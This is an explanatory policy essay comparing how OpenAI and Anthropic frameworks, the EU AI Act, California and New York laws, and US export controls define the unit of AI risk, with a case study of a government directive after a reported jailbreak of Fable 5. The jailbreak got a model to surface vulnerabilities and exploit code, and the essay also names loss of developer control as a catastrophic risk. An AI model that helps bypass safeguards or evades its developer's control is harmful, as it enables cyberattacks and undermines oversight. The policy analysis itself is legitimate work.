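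The outcome also depends on what a document counts as severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harms covered by OpenAI's *Governance Framework* include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Critical cyber threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* and its Tier 3 counterpart in the *Governance Framework* are worded almost identically, but the *Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for harm.

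Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cybersecurity. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber out of the core threats, though he understands the argument that it isn't catastrophic enough on its own. Anthropic limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it ranks highest and handles other legal requirements in separate documents, so it may still address cybersecurity elsewhere.

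| Threshold | Actor | AI component | Baseline | Outcome | Human involvement | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | AI systems | None stated | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | People act with help | Human–AI team |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Well-resourced team | AI systems; "the model" | AI of 2023, as an example | Design and deploy a novel weapon | Team acts without the rare specialist | Human–AI team |
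| OpenAI: High biology | Novices | Model | Tools of 2021 | Create a known threat | Novices act with help | Human–AI team |
| OpenAI: Critical biology, with an expert | An expert | Model | None stated | Develop a novel threat | Expert acts with help | Human–AI team |
| OpenAI: Critical biology, autonomous | None | Model with tools and equipment | None stated | Complete the production cycle | None | System |
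| OpenAI: High cyber | None stated | Model | Existing bottlenecks | Larger-scale operations | Unclear | System or human–AI team |
| OpenAI: Tier 2 cyber | Small organisations | Model | Existing bottlenecks | Larger-scale operations | Organisation acts with help | Human–AI team |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber, finding flaws | None stated | Model with tools | None stated | Exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems | None | System |
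| OpenAI: Critical cyber, whole attacks | Whoever sets the goal | Model | None stated | Carry out a novel attack | High-level goal only | System |

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the Critical cyber threshold. The critique of the 2025 framework had called that threshold extremely high. OpenAI based its conclusion on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, which showed significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

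OpenAI then paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. For other models as capable as Sol, it required monitoring only for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involved tools. The extra precaution thus depended on both the model and what it had access to.

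By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The training data might have contained information about those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently published serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

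Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This is stronger evidence that Astra meets the threshold than the ExploitBench score, because the threshold covers finding new flaws as well as exploiting them.

The evidence still does not fully match the threshold's wording in places. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the examples are a browser and an operating system. It also requires that no human intervene, whereas OpenAI summarised the finding as work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow occasional human help. OpenAI did not state how much the experts contributed during their assessments. However, the framework lets the company judge all its evidence together, and a mistaken Critical rating leads to delay and extra safeguards, while a mistaken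 High rating could leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

OpenAI left out the words "tool-augmented" when it restated the threshold in August and September, although it still mentioned tools in its September summary. The published charts show Astra with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work. OpenAI therefore applies the label to the model using evidence from a particular system with fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer would have.

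In tests of attempts to get around the ordinary product's protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. The refusal rate affects the risk after release but not the capability rating.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI should halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and then judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the final classification as Critical for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to set out its safety practices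 for training.

### What triggers a new assessment

A threshold is little use if a company can change its product without testing again. OpenAI's rule applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses that threshold's risks. Examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system (one that can carry out a series of actions) that substantially advances what AI can do. Significant agents are covered even if only OpenAI's staff use them.

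A change in deployment can also trigger an assessment even when the weights stay the same. Under OpenAI's policy, releasing the weights, letting customers train the model further, or adding significant features can do so if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Smaller updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Most of OpenAI's thresholds refer to a model, but the duty to reassess depends on the system and who can use it.

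For example, on 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. The appendix covers always-on agents called dots, which run on Astra. Someone who read only the release-date version of the card would have missed this important new use of the model.

Anthropic relies more on a timetable, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated AI research. Greater biological capability alone does not trigger this rule.

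A new scaffold around an old model isn't a named trigger for a separate analysis, so Anthropic could leave the analysis until the next Risk Report. That may be too late if the scaffold adds a dangerous ability. But one of Anthropic's other thresholds depends directly on how a system is used. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. An existing model could cross that threshold by being given wider access inside a company, even if its weights didn't change.

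## Which unit AI laws regulate

Suppose the lock company licenses a general-purpose model from a supplier, writes its own scaffold and sells the finished app in Europe and the United States. Both companies might have legal duties, or neither might, depending on how each law defines what it covers. Most of the definitions depend on how much computing power went into training, what the product is for or how much the developer earns, and few depend directly on how much the AI helps a burglar.

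### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks well and that developers can build into many products. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Commission explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Adding a plain chat window is therefore enough. AI agents typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems, so both sets of rules can apply to them.

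The main duties fall on the provider, which develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system for anything other than private purposes. In the lock example, the supplier is the provider of the model, the lock company is the provider of the system, and a hardware shop that uses the app at its counter is a deployer. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the supplier keeps its duties for the model when another company builds it into a product, unless the supplier has explicitly excluded the EU market.

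A provider's duties depend mostly on the system's use. The strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and listed uses in eight areas such as education and law enforcement. Some other systems, including chatbots, must meet transparency rules. Providers of the remaining systems have no duties under the Act. The Commission estimated that these made up 85% of all systems when it proposed the law. A lock app for homeowners would probably need to tell people that they were talking to an AI, but not much more.

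### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with systemic risk. It ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises as the best models improve, and it is hard to apply before anyone has tested the model. The Act therefore presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers).

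An annex to the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) has two ways of estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. A common rule of thumb for the architecture method is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁵, floating-point operations, which is just over the 10²⁵ threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts.

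The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The presumption of systemic risk depends only on how the developer trained the model, while designation can take account of what the model does as part of a system. The Commission uses a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, and applies it to models that can generate language, or images or video from text.

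### What the Code of Practice requires assessors to test

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for providers to show how they meet their duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The model's provider holds the duties, but the tests involve the model, the system and the human–AI team.

Providers must consider model capabilities such as operating autonomously and planning over long periods. The Code also requires testers to elicit a model's capabilities as well as relevant misusers could, and to test it the way they expect people to use it, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. If customers will run a model for days with access to the web, a test in a chat window isn't enough. The Code lists human uplift studies as an example of an evaluation method but doesn't require one for every model.

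This arrangement is sensible before release, when only the provider may have access, but the provider has to guess which scaffolds other people will build. The Code also has limited legal force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, notes that following such a code doesn't create a presumption that a provider has complied with the Act.

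### What the EU can enforce now

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. As Riegler and colleagues describe, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

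The Omnibus left these model rules on schedule but postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. The start date for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Until December 2027, an AI system for screening job applicants won't have to meet the high-risk requirements, even if the model inside it is already subject to the rules on systemic risk.

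Some rules for systems start sooner. From 2 December 2026, providers may not market a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban also covers a system that could foreseeably and reproducibly produce such output, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Providers may still develop the general ability to generate images. The unit is therefore the system with its safeguards in place, and an assessor has to consider whether people could get around them without significant technical changes. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

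Under the Omnibus, who supervises also depends on who makes the model and the system. If companies in the same group make both, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions. If the lock company builds its app on another firm's model, a national authority would normally supervise the app.

### Who becomes a provider by changing a model

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July 2025, deal with when this happens. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes that it does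 if:

training compute used for the change ÷ training compute of the original model > 1/3

Suppose the supplier trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 10²⁵. If the lock company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the ratio is 40% and the company becomes a provider of the modified model. If it uses 3 × 10²³ operations, the ratio is 1% and it doesn't. If it writes a scaffold and leaves the weights unchanged, the ratio is zero, because running the scaffold isn't training, even if it takes a great deal of computing power.

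The ratio is a poor measure of how much each change matters. The large fine-tuning run might raise the number of locks the model can match from 60 to 61 in 100, while a better scaffold raises it from 60 to 75. The threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. Fine-tuning with 5 × 10²² operations would exceed it for a model that took 10²³ to train, but not for the supplier's much larger model, even if it gave both models the same dangerous skill.

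The rule is at least easy to apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification should create a new model, and that companies should become providers by modifying a model only in exceptional circumstances. Without a limit, a small firm that adapted a model to its own paperwork might have to document it as if it had trained the model from scratch. Technology's Legal Edge describes the assessment as case by case, which may allow regulators to cover a small but dangerous change to the weights, though the FAQ seems to describe a fixed limit. Under either reading, the rule does not cover a scaffold, because adding one does not change the model.

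### Should scaffold builders have a duty to assess?

Riegler and colleagues object to that result. In their own experiment, nearly all of a small model's success at finding planted software flaws came from the scaffold, yet the scaffold's builder would have no clear legal duty to assess the combination. They argue that the duty should fall on whoever has control and foresight. The builder chooses the tools, instructions and checks, so it is in the best position to know what they add. A model's provider can't test every scaffold that others might write, or monitor how others use weights it has released.

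Three EU rules can be read as tying responsibility to control. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it or repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then supply documents and access for testing. Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to check the components they build in, including free and open-source software, and makes them responsible for the security of the finished product. Article 8(2) of the revised Product Liability Directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

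Riegler and colleagues argue that these rules may not cover all scaffold builders. Anyone who puts an AI system into service under their own name is a provider, but a company may use a scaffold internally without ever putting it on the market, so the duty might never begin. They add that Article 25, which deals with modifications, assumes there is already a high-risk system to modify, whereas scaffold builders start with a general-purpose model. Companies that build on such models also have fairly light duties, which mostly concern information rather than testing for dangerous abilities.

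The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, which weakens the reply about internal use. A company that builds a scaffold and runs it in-house could therefore already be a provider. But the point about Article 25 is sound. The Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the formal check that high-risk systems must pass, and a bare general-purpose model has no such assessment.

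Even if the lock company is clearly a provider, it has few duties unless its app is high-risk, and it has no general duty to find out how much its scaffold adds to the model's abilities. The Omnibus also postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so that article can't fill the gap before December 2027. Its amended text requires suppliers of parts for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and access they will provide, but it exempts people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The publisher of an open-source scaffold could therefore be exempt from a duty that applies to the publisher of an open-source model.

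Riegler and colleagues don't say who should pay when a scaffold causes harm, and their proposal would need limits. Someone who publishes a general tool that lets models search the web could hardly foresee the lock app, whereas the lock company, which connected the model to makers' catalogues, could. A duty limited to builders who add abilities relevant to a known danger, and who report or rely on the results, would be narrower and much easier to justify than a duty on everyone who writes software around a model.

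### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, starts from the model but limits its main duties to large companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model under the law.

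In California, the company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. This test gives different results from the EU's one-third rule when one company further trains another's model. The figures in the table are invented, and the last column assumes that California counts only the second company's own training.

| Original training | Added by a second company | Ratio | EU: provider of a new model? | California: frontier developer? |
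|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 35% | Yes | No |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 27.5% | No | Yes |
| 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 50% | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | A scaffold only | 0% | No | No |

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law lets them choose the unit, so a threshold could concern either what novices can do with a model or what the model can do alone. Once they publish the framework, the law requires them to follow it.

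The definition of catastrophic risk is more specific and covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, if a frontier model contributes materially in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which normally implies a human–AI team. It might carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, which describes a system acting autonomously. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

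This leaves a gap for cyberattacks by people working with AI, much like the one in OpenAI's cyber tiers. If a skilled attacker supervised a model throughout an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would not seem to fit any of the three, but it would fit if the system had acted unsupervised.

SB 53 also sets an implicit baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a library book as an alternative source, but not a rival's chatbot. The law covers scaffolds only indirectly. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially, so the developer still has to consider combinations in which it did.

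New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. As first signed in December 2025, it defined large developers by their spending on computing power. It also covered some smaller models trained on the output of frontier models, a method called distillation, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with a revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

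The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published on the New York State Senate's page, defines frontier models and catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's law does, and it has no separate rule for distilled models. A small model distilled from a frontier model could therefore have many of its abilities and still fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Large developers must file a statement with a new state office and help pay for its work.

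In both states, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers define "substantially modified" in their own frameworks. A company could include a powerful new scaffold in its definition, but neither law requires it to. Both laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries to the state, normally every three months. These assessments cover some risks that a test of a public product would miss.

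### The federal executive orders

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, based its definition much more directly on capability. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use weapons of mass destruction, which depends on a human–AI team. Another was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and use of software flaws, which a tester could measure in a system.

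The definition included models that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards. An assessor therefore had to consider what users could do with the model after modifying it or removing its safeguards, as well as how it behaved on release. This separated capability from risk well, but the definition didn't specify how much effort and skill to assume in judging whether a model was "easily modified".

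The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which an AI becomes a "covered frontier model". It has no compute threshold or list of dangerous tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

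| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the rule | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Capability on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Main duty-holder | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | No developer; participation is voluntary |
| Who chooses the capability test | The developer | The developer | Federal officials |
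| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing it, or having good reason to believe it happened | None |

A capability benchmark can identify a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. But the order refers to the capabilities of "AI models" without specifying a scaffold, a time limit or how much a person may help. Officials have to choose all three to produce a score, and because the process is classified, outsiders may not learn what they chose.

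The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Even so, in the same month the government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

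## What counts as the controlled item under export law

Export controls limit who may receive sensitive goods and knowledge from a country. For most American items with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets these limits in its Export Administration Regulations. The rules developed around things that cross borders, such as machines, computer chips and blueprints. When someone in Lyon types a question to an AI model on a server in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia and only its answer leaves the country. Whether the rules apply depends on whether the law treats the model, the answer or access to the model as the export.

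### How the rules define an export

An exporter starts by identifying the item. BIS lists the items subject to control on its Commerce Control List, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. An item can be a commodity (a physical thing), software or "technology", which here means the information needed to develop or use a listed item. If the lock company made a controlled machine for opening bank vaults, the machine would be a commodity, its control program would be software, and the repair manual might be technology.

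The exporter then determines whether an export is taking place. Shipping the machine abroad is an export, and so is emailing the manual there. Releasing controlled technology or source code (the version of a program that programmers write and read) to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, letting a Brazilian engineer in Ohio read controlled source code is treated as an export to Brazil, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States.

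According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a "release", and that being able to access technology without actually doing so isn't one. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The Brazilian engineer could therefore use a finished program in Ohio without that counting as an export to Brazil.

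Export rules have traditionally not covered access over the internet. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds that BIS took a similar view of software on American servers. Foreign customers could use the software remotely as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

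Other rules depend on who will receive an item or what they will do with it. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need special permission to receive American items. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software that had reason to know one of its Chinese customers was an alias of a military university on the list. Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced combined penalties of $140 million. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

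| Rule | What it applies to | Closest unit | Lock company example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed item | A thing, a program or information | Model, if the item is the weights | Sending the weights to an office abroad |
| Deemed export | A release to a foreign national in the United States | Model, plus the recipient's nationality | Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights |
| Remote access | Traditionally a service, not an export | System | Letting a customer abroad use the app |
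| End-use or end-user control | The recipient and the purpose | A person or organisation | Supplying a firm on the Entity List |

Model weights fit the idea of an item well, because anyone with enough computing power can copy and run them. End-user rules apply according to who the person is and what they intend, whereas a study of a human–AI team measures how well the person performs with the AI. An unskilled spy and a skilled one therefore need the same licence, even if an AI helps only one of them.

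### Intrusion software

BIS had entries for hacking tools before it wrote one for AI models. The regulations define "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions.

The main entries, 4A005 for equipment and 4D004 for software, cover products specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, but they don't list intrusion software itself. Another entry, 4E001, covers technology for developing intrusion software, with an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and responding to attacks.

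The unit of analysis here is a purpose-built tool. A general-purpose model is hard to describe as "specially designed" for breaking into computers, even if it is very good at it. A scaffold written to make a general model produce intrusion software would fit the wording better. The entries could therefore cover the scaffold but not the weights, which supply most of the skill. The EU's one-third rule does nearly the reverse, since it can cover a change to the weights but never a scaffold. The entries also contain no measure of capability, so they cover even a weak tool if it was designed for intrusion and may miss a powerful general-purpose one.

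### The 2025 entry for model weights

Entry 4E091 took the opposite approach. BIS created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, regardless of the model's purpose, scaffold or safeguards. If the lock company had trained a model with that much compute, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to many countries, even if the model refused every question about locks.

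The rule also dealt with rented computers, because a foreign firm could train a model in an American company's data centre and then take the weights home. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of covered weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* told companies to treat some requests for help with training as a warning sign. The cloud service mattered because of the weights it would produce, so the model remained the unit of analysis.

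Writers have variously called this rule rescinded and unenforced. Each description is right for a different period:

- **13 January 2025:** The rule took effect, but most companies had until 15 May to comply.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.
- **12 May 2026:** GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, because BIS had not completed the steps needed to repeal it.
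- **19 November 2026:** A new rule took effect that formally repealed most of the old one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091.

The May 2025 announcement was confusing because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it both as a web page that "announced" a rescission and as a document that "initiated" one. In its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS states that it never enforced the old rule. So 4E091 was still in the regulations when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but nobody was applying it.

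### Remote access to chips

The rule of November 2026 also narrowed the traditional exemption for cloud computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

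The licence still applies to the chips, and the remote customer matters only as part of their end use. BIS could therefore restrict remote computing without treating all remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster notes that the control can also apply later, if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. But the limit is based on computing power, so it leaves open whether a company exports a model by letting someone abroad query it.

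### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, produced code showing how an attacker could use it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, by contrast, described a narrow bypass that had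 revealed a handful of minor flaws.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. It named both models and required a licence to send them abroad or release them to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The restriction was defined by model and nationality, and neither closely matched the reported problem. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it revealed little new about Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. Nationality is also a rough guide to danger, since the test would have cleared an American criminal but excluded a foreign engineer who could help repair the safeguards. Commerce had cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from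 every country.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to have access. The approval also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Access now depended on who the users were and which organisation was responsible for them, rather than on nationality alone.

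The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 (a smaller AI that screens requests and answers) to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examined the safeguards. The weights could stay as they were because the decision now concerned the system around them. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

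If a technique were blocked 99% of the time, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anthropic says that the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. The block rate also covers only the reported technique, so it is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported.

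According to Anthropic, the federal testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier influenced the decision. Anthropic also found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. This is good evidence that the bypass added little to the tools attackers already had, but it doesn't measure what Fable 5 could do without any safeguards.

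### Whether access counts as a release

The directive depended partly on the claim that letting a foreign national use Fable 5 counts as a release of the model, and no court has settled whether it does. Harvard Law Review argues that it does not, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS has usually treated release as the transfer of things like these, and cloud computing as a service. On this view, Commerce had no authority to stop foreign nationals in the United States from using the models, although it could probably control an employee's direct access to the weights.

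The best argument for the government's position is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a foreign company can copy many of a model's abilities this way, access to the model may be worth nearly as much as its weights. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign AI companies do this.

Harvard Law Review replies by comparing a model's answers to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It argues that the rule should treat laborious extraction from a model's answers the same way.

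The reply is a good argument against treating a single conversation as a release. It is weaker when a company sends millions of questions to copy the model, because the extraction is then actual, not just possible. But that would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign national. The copy might also have similar abilities without containing any of the original weights, so a rule against distillation would have to control capability rather than a particular file.

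The same essay suggests that Anthropic might rely on an exception for widely distributed software. This is somewhat at odds with the essay's main argument, since a company that never gives its users the model has not really distributed it.

Rozenshtein offers a theory that avoids the problem of release by treating individual answers as the export. An answer needed to develop a controlled hacking tool could itself be "technology", and the user has clearly received it. The answer could therefore need a licence even if the weights stay in Virginia.

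This is the most plausible way to bring a hosted model within the existing rules, but it supports a narrower restriction than the one Commerce imposed. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and 4E001 has an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named whole models without identifying particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone develop. Commerce would have to argue that it could block all the answers to stop a few. As Rozenshtein says, that argument depends on whether the company's filters work. An assessor can find this out only by testing the system with its safeguards on.

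Each theory therefore calls for different evidence:

| What the law treats as the export | Unit to examine | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Model | Who can copy them |
| Each controlled answer | System with safeguards | How often such answers reach users |
| Any access by a foreign national | System and user | Who has access, whatever they ask |
| Abilities copied by distillation | System and organisation | How much of the capability someone could copy through the service |

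The Treasury might have had a different route, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But those sanctions rest on a different law, which protects "informational materials" from control, and the AI's answers might qualify.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the directive went beyond the export control statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The court therefore did not rule on whether access is an export.

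Congress could settle the question by changing the law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the existing rules don't clearly cover such access. The bill is reasonable evidence that the House believed this, but legislators also pass laws to confirm powers an agency may already have.

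### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale's first two criteria cover what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two cover how soon it could cause real harm.

| Criterion | When the score is high | What it measures |
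|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond existing tools | Human–AI team: uplift over other tools |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets or types of attack | System: how much the safeguards fail to block |
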